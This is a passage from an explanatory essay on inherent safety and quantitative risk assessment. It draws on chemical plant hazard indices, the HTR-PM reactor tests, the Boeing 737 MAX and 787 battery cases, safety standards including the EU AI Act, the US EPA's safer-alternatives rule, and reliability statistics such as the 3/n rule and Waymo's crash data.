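Designers can use a hazard index to put numbers on a comparison like Bayer's. Dow Chemical's Fire and Explosion Index ranks processes by the physical damage a fire or explosion could do, using factors such as the amount of flammable material, the temperature and the pressure. Dow has a separate index for toxic releases into the air. Both give better scores to processes that hold less hazardous material or run under milder conditions, though neither was meant to measure inherent safety. In the 1990s, researchers at Loughborough University in England developed one of the first indices specifically for inherent safety.

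Many indices score each hazard and add up the scores, weighting some hazards more than others. The index is the sum of w × s, where s is the score for a hazard and w is its weight. Here is an invented index for the invented plant, assuming the ingredients for making the toxic liquid are flammable. A higher score is worse.

| | Buy the liquid and store 40 tonnes | Make it as needed |
|---|---|---|
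| Toxic release | 10 | 2 |
| Fire | 2 | 8 |
| Transport | 3 | 1 |
| Total with equal weights | 15 | 11 |
| Total with fire counted three times | 19 | 27 |
| Total with toxic release counted three times | 35 | 15 |

Making the liquid as needed scores better than the 40-tonne tank if the hazards have equal weight, but worse if fire has triple weight. The plant's owner might well prefer to give fire triple weight, because a fire would destroy the owner's property, while a toxic cloud would mostly harm the neighbours. An index that covered only fire would rate the tank much better.

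The National Research Council committee complained that the origin of the weights in published inherent safety indices is often unclear. It listed more than thirty publications from 2002 to 2010 on measuring inherent safety, but found no agreement on which method to use and little adoption by industry. It suggested borrowing methods from decision theory in which the people affected state their own weights, so that others can see and dispute them.

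Some comparisons don't need weights. In Bayer's, for example, DuPont's process is at least as good as Enichem's in every column shown above and better in two. Indices can also help a team see which feature of a design contributes most to its score, but they are much less useful for proving to neighbours that a company chose the right option.

### Hazards that move or change

A smaller tank needs more deliveries, which can shift danger onto the roads. The invented plant uses about 1,750 tonnes of the liquid a year. With a 40-tonne tank, it could take 88 deliveries of up to 20 tonnes each. With a 4-tonne tank, it would need at least 438, because no delivery could exceed 4 tonnes. A real plant with a smaller tank might also switch from rail cars to trucks, which hold about a tenth as much. The National Research Council pointed out that a spill on the road can happen anywhere, and that the local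 emergency crew may know little about the chemical.

Each truck would carry less, so the worst road accident might be less severe, though accidents would be more frequent. Which arrangement is safer depends on the route and who lives along it. Making the liquid on site would end these deliveries, but trucks might then have to bring in the ingredients.

Hazards can also move to a supplier. CEP notes that a water treatment works that replaces chlorine with bleach may increase the amount of chlorine at the factory that makes the bleach. A plant that makes MIC from diphenyl carbonate needs no phosgene, but its supplier may use phosgene to make the diphenyl carbonate. Rhône-Poulenc looked at a way to avoid phosgene in that step as well.

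Other changes replace one hazard with another. Early refrigerators used toxic gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. Manufacturers replaced them with chlorofluorocarbons, which are far less toxic and do not burn, but scientists later found that chlorofluorocarbons damage the ozone layer.

Union Carbide made a trade of this kind at its Institute plant in 1978. It had produced carbaryl there without MIC since 1961, but the process was corrosive and heavily polluting. The new process used MIC, but it was cleaner and raised the yield from 86% to 92%. Carbaryl then became the plant's largest use of MIC. The National Research Council committee called this the "wrong" direction for anyone concerned only with MIC, but thought the overall risk might well have fallen. The committee did not quantify either harm, so this is only a possibility.

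These cases are good reasons to check whether a change creates new hazards or moves the existing one off site, but they do not justify keeping a large stock of hazardous material without considering the alternatives.

Cost is a harder objection to answer for existing plants. A new process can mean new equipment, a period of learning and lost sales. Some changes are cheap, such as using relief valves that fit only one way, but they rarely remove the largest hazards.

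A company can also underestimate what a change is worth. A National Research Council committee gave the example of an accident that would cost a company $50 million and has a 3% chance of happening each year. The expected cost is $1.5 million a year, so a measure that halves the chance is worth up to $750,000 a year. This figure is too low if it leaves out harm to neighbours that the company will never have to pay for, which is one argument for legally requiring companies to study safer alternatives. It is also too low if analysts have underestimated how often safeguards fail together. The committee suspected that this second mistake leads companies to add safeguards where an inherently safer design would be much safer at a reasonable cost, though it could not say how often.

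### Testing a reactor without its cooling

Companies usually rely on calculation and argument to support the claim that a design is inherently safer. The designers of HTR-PM, a nuclear power plant at Shidao Bay in China, were able to test part of their claim.

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and if this decay heat can't escape, the fuel may melt. Conventional reactors have emergency cooling systems to prevent this. The HTR-PM reactor reduces the hazard itself by producing much less heat in each cubic metre of its core. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* puts this at about 3.2 megawatts per cubic metre, roughly one-thirtieth of the figure for a common type of commercial reactor. The fuel consists of tiny coated particles inside graphite spheres 6 cm across, and the coatings hold in radioactive material up to about 1,620°C. Decay heat can pass through the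 core and the vessel wall to a cooling system outside without a pump. The low power density is an inherent property, while the outer cooling system is closer to a passive safeguard.

The HTR-PM plant has two reactors. Operators tested one on 13 August 2023 and the other on 1 September, according to Tsinghua University's *Chinese HTR-PM Demo begins commercial operation*. Each was producing 200 megawatts of heat. The operators cut the power supply, which stopped the blowers that circulate helium through the core and the pumps that feed water to the steam generators. They also isolated the steam generators so that no heat could leave through them. NucNet reported that temperatures stabilized within 36 hours. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), who include the plant's designers, concluded that they had demonstrated inherent safety at commercial scale for the first time.

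GRS, a German organisation that studies reactor safety, accepted the result but objected to calling HTR-PM an "inherently safe" reactor. GRS's *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant* describes it instead as a reactor with some inherently safe characteristics. The tests began at 80% of each reactor's design power of 250 megawatts, so there was correspondingly less decay heat to remove. The shutdown rods also went into the core, as they would in a normal emergency stop. The tests therefore showed that decay heat could escape, but not that the chain reaction would die down without the rods.

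Japanese researchers have tested that condition on a much smaller reactor, the HTTR. In JAEA's *Experiment to Demonstrate That HTGR Stabilizes the Safety State* (2025), they used neither control rods nor forced cooling. Power fell almost to zero within 15 minutes because the chain reaction slows as the core heats up. About 14 hours later, power rose again temporarily as xenon, a neutron-absorbing gas, decayed. This supports the principle behind HTR-PM, but a small core loses heat more easily than a large one.

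HTR-PM also has hazards that neither experiment tested. If air gets into the core, it can oxidise the hot graphite. Water can do the same and can also speed up the chain reaction. The steam generator runs at a higher pressure than the helium, so a leak would push water towards the core. The designers placed the steam generator lower than the reactor and provided ways to isolate it and relieve its pressure. GRS considers serious damage from air unlikely, because it would take two leaks at once.

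The low power density has drawbacks. The plant's electricity costs about 20% more than that of conventional reactors, Power Magazine reports, though the designers expect mass production to reduce the cost. Designers usually limit each reactor of this type to about 200 megawatts of heat so that it can still cool itself, according to Dong (2025), in *Featured article on Nature Communications*. A large power station therefore needs several reactors, each with its own steam generator that could leak.

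## Adding safeguards and deciding whether they are enough

Even HTR-PM, whose core produces little heat per cubic metre, relies on an outer cooling system and on equipment to isolate a leaking steam generator. Most designs leave some hazard that engineers must control with safeguards, and somebody must then decide how many are enough.

### What each type of safeguard depends on

Passive safeguards, unlike active and procedural ones, need no human, mechanical or other energy input, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). But a passive safeguard can stop working without anyone noticing. A dike around the hypothetical tank would need a drain for rainwater, and if somebody left the drain valve open, a spill would run out through it.

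For the automatic shut-off to work, the sensor must read the level correctly, the controller must send the command, and the valve must close. The shut-off is idle most of the time, so a fault can stay hidden until the next test or emergency. If hidden faults occur at a rate of λ per year and staff test the device every T years, a fault lasts an average of T/2 years before a test reveals it. The device is therefore out of action for a fraction of about λT/2 of the time.

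If the shut-off develops a hidden fault once in 50 years, λ is 0.02 per year. If managers test it every year, it will fail about 1 time in 100 when the plant needs it. If they save money by testing it every five years, the same hardware will fail about 1 time in 20.

The alarm depends on a person. If it sounds when the tank has room for 2 more tonnes, and the truck pumps 20 tonnes an hour, the operator has six minutes to notice the alarm, believe it and stop the delivery.

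Safeguards of this kind failed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England on 11 December 2005, when a tank overflowed with petrol. According to the official report, *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), the level gauge had stuck, so the alarms that depended on it never sounded. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but staff did not know that it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The vapour exploded and injured 43 people.

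### A layer of protection analysis

Engineers often use layer of protection analysis to decide whether a hazard has enough safeguards. It is simpler than a full quantitative risk assessment because it follows one chain of events at a time, usually with figures rounded to the nearest power of ten. The analyst estimates how often the chain starts, then multiplies that frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails when needed.

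For the invented tank, the chain starts with a delivery that is too large for the space left:

| Step | Assumed figure | How often events get this far |
|---|---|---|
| A delivery starts to overfill the tank | 0.1 a year | Once in 10 years |
| The alarm and operator fail to stop it | 0.1 | Once in 100 years |
| The automatic shut-off fails | 0.01 | Once in 10,000 years |
| The scrubber fails | 0.01 | Once in 1 million years |

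The result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one toxic release per million years. The company compares this with its limit for accidents of that severity. Suppose the limit for a release that could kill neighbours is one per 100,000 years. The tank passes, because its estimated frequency is a tenth of the limit. Without the scrubber, the frequency would be ten times the limit, and the company would know how much more protection to add.

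An analyst should count a safeguard only if it could stop the accident by itself, it works independently of the original fault and the other safeguards counted, and staff can check that it works.

Suppose the alarm and the shut-off use the same level sensor. A sensor stuck at a low reading would disable both (a common-cause failure), so the analyst should count only one of them. Counting the shut-off but not the alarm gives a release once in 100,000 years, exactly at the limit. Suppose also that engineers sized the scrubber for the small amount of vapour the tank gives off in normal use. It would then be too small for an overflow, and the estimate for the same plant would become once in 1,000 years.

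The limit in this example applies to a single chain of events, so a cracked tank or a burst hose would need its own analysis. If a site has 50 such chains and each just meets the limit, a serious release would occur about once every 2,000 years on average.

The multiplication does not include the size of the tank. A 4-tonne tank would need about five times as many deliveries. If every delivery is equally likely to go wrong, overfilling would start about 0.5 times a year, and the estimate would rise from one release per million years to five. Only the severity rating can reflect the smaller worst case. If the company's scale puts 4-tonne and 40-tonne releases in the same category, the smaller tank will look five times worse.

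### The Boeing 737 MAX

In a calculation like this one, a failed safeguard does nothing. Real safeguards can also act when they should not, and on the Boeing 737 MAX this caused two crashes.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. Because the aircraft sits low on the ground, Boeing mounted the engines further forward and higher. When the nose pointed steeply upwards relative to the airflow, the engine housings produced extra lift that pushed the nose up further. Pilots would then have felt less resistance in the controls than the certification rules required. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

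The aircraft had two sensors to measure its angle to the airflow, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If that sensor read too high, the software would push the nose down in normal flight, and could do so repeatedly. Without MCAS, a faulty sensor could not have moved the tail in this way. False readings set off the software on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

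Boeing had relied on pilots to deal with an unwanted activation of MCAS, and assumed they would respond within about four seconds. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing also left MCAS out of the manuals it gave airline pilots.

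The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had covered the unwanted tail movement but not the other effects of a failed sensor. In the accidents, the failed sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The fault that triggered the software therefore also made it harder for the pilots to work out what was happening. An analyst who followed the rule on independence would have been wary of counting the pilots as a separate safeguard.

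Boeing later changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and always leaves pilots enough control to overcome it. The Federal Aviation Administration cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. The MAX still needs the software because Boeing did not move the engines, but a single false reading can no longer cause the same damage. Anyone who adds an active safeguard should ask what it will do if its input is wrong.

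### The order of preference in standards and law

Added safeguards can fail or cause new problems, so many safety standards call for designers to try changing the design first. These include the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety (MIL-STD-882E) and the standards for machinery (ISO 12100) and medical devices (ISO 14971). Article 9(5) of the European Union's AI Act applies a similar order to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those companies use to select job applicants.

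| Document | First | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Eliminate the hazard by choice of design, or else alter the design to reduce the risk | Add engineered devices, then warning devices | Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment |
| ISO 12100 | Inherently safe design | Guards and other protective measures | Information for users |
| ISO 14971 | Inherently safe design and manufacture | Protective measures in the device or its manufacture | Safety information and, where appropriate, training |
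| AI Act, Article 9(5) | Eliminate or reduce risks through design and development | Mitigation and control of risks that developers cannot eliminate | Information and, where appropriate, training for the organisations using the system |

At the invented plant, all three engineering standards would rank shrinking the tank above adding a second shut-off. MIL-STD-882E would also rank the shut-off above the alarm, as would ISO 12100, which classes sirens and warning lights as information for users.

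The AI Act's wording makes it easier to pass off a safeguard as a design change than the engineering standards do. MIL-STD-882E starts with eliminating the hazard, while the Act's first step is to eliminate or reduce risks, which developers can do just by making harm less likely. A developer who builds an output filter into a system could therefore argue that it reduces risk "through adequate design and development". By contrast, ISO 12100 assigns a guard added to a dangerous machine to the second step, however early the engineer thought of it.

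However, the Act looks stricter than MIL-STD-882E on cost. Developers must eliminate or reduce risks by design as far as is "technically feasible", with no mention of expense. MIL-STD-882E calls for the lowest acceptable risk "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance".

ISO 12100 and ISO 14971 also require designers to check whether a protective measure creates new hazards, which was the issue with MCAS. But a team could nominally comply with any of these documents by writing that a design change was not feasible and moving on to protective devices. A reviewer should ask which alternatives the team considered and why it rejected each one.

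The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the Council of the EU approved a delay in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in eight listed areas. They apply from August 2028 to systems built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. The delay did not cover the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which took effect on 2 August 2026.

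Developers of high-risk systems therefore do not yet have to follow Article 9(5). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complained that the EU had mostly given itself more time. Mills reports that the risk management duties are unchanged.

### The US rule on safer alternatives

In 2024, the US EPA required some chemical plants to consider safety measures in order of preference. Its Risk Management Program covers sites that hold more than a set quantity of a listed dangerous substance. The 2024 rule applies to refineries and chemical manufacturers with processes in the program's strictest tier. They must study safer alternatives, considering inherently safer designs first, then passive, active and procedural safeguards, and document what they considered. Sidley's *U.S. EPA Issues Latest Proposal to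 Amend the Risk Management Program* (2026) notes that they must repeat the study at least every five years.

Some of these sites must also assess whether inherently safer designs are practicable and carry out at least one improvement. These requirements apply to sites within a mile of another refinery or chemical plant that the program covers, refineries that use highly toxic hydrogen fluoride in making fuel, and sites that have had a reportable accident since their last hazard analysis. EPA counted 662 such sites in 2023. The improvement can be a passive safeguard, such as a blast wall, or a combination of active and procedural safeguards that reduces risk as much, so even these sites, which face the rule's strictest requirements, do not have to remove a hazard.

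EPA first required such studies in 2017, repealed the requirement in 2019, and restored and extended it in 2024, giving companies until 10 May 2027 to comply. On 24 February 2026 it proposed dropping all three duties for existing processes but keeping the study for new processes in the strictest tier, in any industry. Under this proposal, the owner of the invented plant would not have to explain why it needs to store 40 tonnes, but a company designing the same plant from scratch would.

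EPA objects mainly to the cost of the three duties, which it estimates at about $209 million a year for the 662 sites. Accidents at those sites caused an average of $278 million in damage a year from 2014 to 2023, so the duties would have to prevent about 75% of the damage to pay for themselves. EPA says it has no data suggesting that they would prevent even half.

This comparison is less reliable for rare disasters. An accident that costs $10 billion and happens once a century adds $100 million a year to the expected damage, but any ten-year record has about a 90% chance of missing it. EPA also acknowledges that its damage figures leave out some kinds of harm.

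EPA's second argument is that existing rules are working, since reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The State of Oklahoma (2026) and other states supporting the proposal called the studies "unproven". A group of states and municipalities opposing it argued, in comments published by the California Attorney General, that Congress wanted to prevent rare, severe accidents as well as reduce the total. They also said that recent figures are incomplete because companies report accidents late.

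EPA also points out that most accidents with effects beyond the site happened outside the group of 662. But that group makes up only about 6% of sites in the program and had 91 of the 335 accidents, or 27%, which is about six times as many per site as elsewhere. Some of this difference arises because having an accident is one way to join the group. Even so, the figures are weak evidence that EPA chose the wrong sites in 2024.

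There is little direct evidence on whether the studies prevent accidents. New Jersey already has similar requirements. In 2019 EPA concluded that places with such rules had accident rates no lower than the national rate. By 2022 it had decided that New Jersey's relevant industries had too few accidents, between zero and two a year, to support a conclusion.

EPA's argument about timing is stronger. It cites the National Research Council's report on Bayer for the view that the best opportunity for inherently safer design comes early, and it warns that changing an established process can introduce new hazards. It also found estimates that modifying or replacing a single hydrogen fluoride unit would cost $50 million to $900 million.

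Today's hazards are at existing plants, however, and some of those plants can reduce them. Bayer announced an 80% cut in its maximum stock of methyl isocyanate at a decades-old plant. The BlueGreen Alliance (2026), which opposes the proposal, gives the example of wastewater plants that switched from chlorine gas to bleach. The 2024 duty does not cover wastewater plants, so this example is evidence that existing sites can change, but not that the rule would make them do so.

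EPA now argues that several layers of safeguards may protect people as well as some inherently safer technologies, or better. Its earlier view, as summarised by the consultancy Primatech, was that removing a hazard, where feasible, is preferable to adding layers, which is closer to Kletz's position. The newer view depends on safeguards being independent and on staff keeping them in working order, and neither was true at Bhopal.

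The case for dropping the study is weaker than the case for dropping the compulsory improvements. EPA estimates that the studies cost about $18.5 million a year, compared with about $169 million for the improvements. It argues that assessing a safer design without adopting it brings no benefit, but a company that has to write down its alternatives may find one it wants to adopt. That is presumably why EPA would keep the study for new processes. EPA has also asked for comments on a narrower duty for processes with "heightened risk", such as those at sites where an accident injured people offsite.

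EPA appears not to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, written after the comment period closed, expected one by the end of the year. Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* still described the change as a proposal on 24 September. Sidley expects EPA to finish before the May 2027 deadline or postpone it, and expects opponents to challenge any final rule in court. Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* advises companies that the 2024 deadlines remain in force until EPA acts.

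## Testing and calculating the safety of a finished system

The layer of protection analysis of the invented tank used an assumed failure rate of 1 in 100 for the automatic shut-off. Engineers could check that figure by triggering the shut-off repeatedly and counting how often the valve stays open, but they would need to decide how many successes in a row are enough.

### What a clean record proves

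Suppose a device fails with probability p each time it is needed, whatever happened before. The chance that it works n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long run of successes is unlikely if p is large, so such a run is evidence that p is small. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would produce the run less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the largest remaining value of p is about 3/n.

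After n trials without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100 therefore takes about 300 tests without a failure. A plant that tests its shut-off once a year would need 300 years, though 300 plants with identical shut-offs could do it in one year. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the engineers would need about 470 tests in total to show the same 1 in 100 limit.

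The approximation is inaccurate for very short runs, but the original equation still works. One success in one trial gives 1 − p = 0.05, which rules out only failure rates above 95%. Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019) similarly noted of spacecraft, in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, that one success shows only that the reliability is not zero.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, that the device stays the same throughout, and that somebody notices every failure. Three hundred tests with clean water would reveal little about a valve that the toxic liquid slowly corrodes.

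### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years of continuous testing for one system, or 34 years for 10,000 copies tested at the same time.

Butler and Finelli of NASA worked through an even stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, or more than a million years on one computer. They added that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

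Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could save time by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. They fitted a curve to these figures and extended it. By their projection, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because a bug that rarely causes a failure takes a long time to detect. For five other programs, the equivalent time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

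Software that acts rarely is an exception, because the test time depends on the number of inputs. Flight control software handles at least ten inputs a second, or 36 trillion in a billion hours. If a program receives only one input a day and testers can run each one in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from more than a million years to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli thought few real-time systems would qualify.

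Ashmore (2014) was more hopeful, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This is compatible with Littlewood's conclusion, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the reliability levels anyone can scientifically justify are "relatively modest". Three thousand realistic trials of an emergency shut-off could support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but no feasible number of trials will support a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

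### The driverless car record

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Road crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars had a death rate no higher than this, a company would have to drive them 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take more than twelve years to cover that distance.

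Companies now have fleets large enough to cover such distances. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. In a statement of 24 September, the company reported 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, and 95% fewer that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with human drivers in the same areas.

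The second percentage is based on only three crashes involving Waymo's cars. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Luck is a poor explanation for this gap, because even if the cars' true average over that distance were nine crashes, they would have had three or fewer only about 2% of the time.

There is still too little evidence to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths, so even driving that far with no deaths would fall just short of their standard. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately.

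Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports it must file with federal regulators. It also publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objection that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so the result does not show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver.

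Waymo also combines the miles from many versions of its software, but the 3/n rule applies to a system that does not change. A bad update could make the cars more dangerous long before the combined record showed it. Waymo therefore uses a separate review to decide whether each new version is ready, and treats the crash record as a check on that review.

The company could collect this evidence only by putting the cars on public roads. Regulators may accept that when the alternative is human drivers, who already crash often. Nobody would accept testing the hypothetical plant by running it, where demonstrating a rate of one toxic release per million years would take 3 million years of operation.

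### Event trees and fault trees

Since nobody can test for such rare accidents directly, engineers calculate their frequency from events common enough to measure. Quantitative risk assessment usually combines two kinds of diagram.

An event tree starts with something going wrong and works forward. It divides into two branches at each safeguard, one for success and one for failure, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path. This is the tree for a delivery that is too large for the invented tank, written as a table:

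| What happens | Calculation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| The operator hears the alarm and stops the delivery | 0.1 × 0.9 | Once in 11 years |
| The operator does not stop it, but the shut-off works | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.99 | Once in 100 years |
| The tank overflows, but the scrubber cleans the vapour | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 | Once in 10,000 years |
| The tank overflows and the scrubber fails | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | Once in 1 million years |

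The layer of protection analysis covered only the last of these paths. A full assessment covers all of them and what happens after the release, with branches for wind direction and the number of people at home.

In a fault tree, the analyst works backwards from an accident, asking what could cause it and connecting the causes with "and" or "or". If several things must all fail, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided the failures are independent. If any one cause is enough, the analyst adds the causes' frequencies, which is accurate when those frequencies are small.

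The invented plant's fault tree has one branch for overfilling and another for a cracked tank wall. Suppose cracks cause 10 releases per million years. Overfilling adds one, so the total is 11.

### When the alarm and the shut-off share a sensor

If the alarm and the shut-off share a level sensor, their failures are not independent. Suppose the sensor has a 0.005 probability of being stuck at a low reading when a delivery goes wrong, and the earlier figures of 0.1 and 0.01 cover every other reason for the alarm and the shut-off to fail.

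Both now fail if the sensor is stuck or if each fails independently. The probability of this is about 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.005, or 0.006. The frequency of a toxic release from overfilling becomes 0.1 × 0.006 × 0.01, or 6 per million years, of which 5 are due to the sensor. The total is six times the earlier figure.

Layer of protection analysis, which counted the shut-off but not the alarm, gave 10 per million years. Its estimate is cautious here, but the fault tree is more useful for deciding what to fix. If the plant bought a shut-off valve ten times as reliable, the fault tree's estimate would fall only from 6 to 5.1. Giving the shut-off its own sensor would bring that estimate back to about 1.

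Analysts can include a shared sensor in a fault tree because they know about it. Other shared causes of failure, such as a bad batch of valves or a technician who makes the same mistake on each one, are harder to identify in advance. To allow for them, analysts often assume that some fraction of a device's failures will affect every copy at once. Suppose a plant has two identical shut-offs that each fail 1 time in 100. If their failures were independent, both would fail 1 time in 10,000. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, both would fail about 1 time in 1,000, and adding a third copy would hardly improve this.

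Wrongly assuming that failures are independent can produce absurdly low failure probabilities. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) describes an assessment that gave a mechanical containment system a failure probability of 10⁻⁷² because the analysts assumed that its twelve restraining bolts would fail independently. If each bolt has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, multiplying the twelve probabilities gives this figure. But anyone who fitted one bolt badly might well have fitted all twelve badly, and a single overload could break them together.

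Common-cause failures also appear in accident records. Rae and colleagues cite a review of 609 aircraft accident and incident reports that confirmed such failures in 11% of them. This is only indirect evidence of bad calculations, because accident reports seldom refer to the original risk assessment.

Software developers sometimes have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on, hoping that the teams will not make the same mistake. Butler and Finelli objected that, at the reliability aircraft need, nobody can confirm that the versions fail independently, because that would take as much testing as measuring the reliability directly, which is infeasible.

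### Whether different teams get the same answer

With a shared sensor, the hypothetical tank has an estimated 6 releases per million years from overfilling, which is below the company's limit of 10 for that chain of events. The true frequency would exceed the limit if it were more than about 1.7 times the estimate, so whether the tank meets the limit depends on whether the method is that accurate.

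When accidents are rare, operating experience cannot show whether a calculated risk is accurate. By the 3/n rule, forty years without an accident show only that the rate is probably below one in 13 years. Rae and colleagues therefore looked for evidence on whether different teams reach similar figures for the same plant, because if competent analysts' figures differ greatly, most of them must be wrong.

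Rae and colleagues found three sets of benchmark exercises in which several teams assessed the same reference plants. The teams used the same source data to calculate the likelihood that a gas release would kill members of the public. Their answers commonly differed by a factor of more than a thousand, and in some cases by a factor of up to a million. Rae and colleagues found no study that contradicted this.

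If estimates differ by six orders of magnitude, one team could expect a release from a tank once in a thousand years and another could expect one from the same tank once in a billion years. If the limit were one release in 100,000 years, the first team would call for urgent changes and the second would see no reason to spend anything.

The organisers let the teams choose their own methods, partly because they wanted to see how practice differed between countries. A regulator who prescribed one method and one set of failure rates would probably get results that agreed more closely and were easier to compare, but the teams could then all make the same error.

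One such error is leaving out causes of accidents. Rae and colleagues cite a study that compared hazard analyses of several chemical plants with the accidents and incidents of the following years and found significant gaps in the analyses, especially for management and design problems. In their own experience, assessments often omit whole categories of causes, such as software or maintenance. The total may then be a fair estimate of the risk from the causes included, but readers will take it as the risk from all causes.

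Omissions from a list of possible accidents matter most for new technology. Youngblood and Dezfuli ask readers to imagine estimating road deaths without any statistics, by listing every way drivers could collide. Someone with little experience of driving would miss many of them. They note that the first few flights of a new type of rocket have been relatively risky for this reason, and that rockets usually become more reliable as engineers correct the faults that appear in flight.

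### The Boeing 787 battery

The Boeing 787 provided an unusually clear test of a safety prediction about new technology. It was the first large airliner designed with permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. Each aircraft had two batteries with eight cells each. An overheated cell can vent smoke and flammable liquid. In its safety assessment, Boeing estimated that venting would occur about once in 10 million flight hours.

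On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Boeing 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later, a battery failed on another 787 in Japan, and aviation authorities grounded the fleet, which had flown about 52,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two or more events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000. The Japan Transport Safety Board later counted three events in less than 250,000 hours, which is at least 120 times the predicted rate.

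The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traced the estimate to the cell manufacturer, GS Yuasa. The company had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, and none had vented or overheated. It derived a failure rate statistically from this record.

The industrial cells' operating record may have been long enough to show a rate below one event in 10 million flight hours. That takes 30 million flight hours without a failure, or 480 million hours for individual cells, which the 14,000 industrial cells would reach in about four years if they ran continuously. But there was no evidence that they had operated under conditions similar to those of the aircraft cells. The NTSB found no documented comparison of the two kinds of cell's workloads or environments, and the industrial cells had never been exposed to the altitude changes of a flight. The NTSB still judged GS Yuasa's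 statistical method consistent with industry practice.

The assessment was also wrong about what would happen after a cell failed. Boeing knew that an internal short circuit could make a cell overheat, but assumed that the heat would not spread to other cells or start a fire. It based this assumption mainly on one test in November 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a nail through a cell. The cell gave off smoke, but the neighbouring cells did not vent.

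That test used an early version of the battery at a mild temperature, without the electrical grounding it would have on the aircraft. When investigators repeated it at the battery's maximum operating temperature, the failure spread to every cell. In Japanese tests, it spread in both batteries that were grounded as on the aircraft, but not in the ungrounded one. The fault tree that Boeing gave the Japanese investigators had no branch for heat spreading between cells, so the fire risk calculated from it would have been wrong even with perfectly accurate failure rates.

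Boeing's assessment did not state this assumption, and neither Boeing's reviewers nor the Federal Aviation Administration's noticed the omission. The NTSB thought a more cautious assessment would have allowed for the failure spreading, and that reviewers would then probably have required better tests or a battery installation that could survive the loss of every cell.

Boeing eventually added insulation between the cells of the 787's lithium-ion batteries and put each battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a duct to the outside of the aircraft. It also tried to make cell failures rarer, but the enclosure should protect the aircraft even if failures are again more common than estimated. The redesign still relies on safeguards because the aircraft keeps its lithium-ion batteries.

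### Why do the calculation at all?

In 2004, the nuclear engineer George Apostolakis published an enthusiastic defence of quantitative risk assessment. According to Rae and colleagues, he deliberately defended the attempt to put numbers on risk rather than the resulting total. He argued that the attempt makes systems safer because it helps people rank the possible accidents, combine knowledge from different fields, talk to others with a stake in the decision, and see where they need more information.

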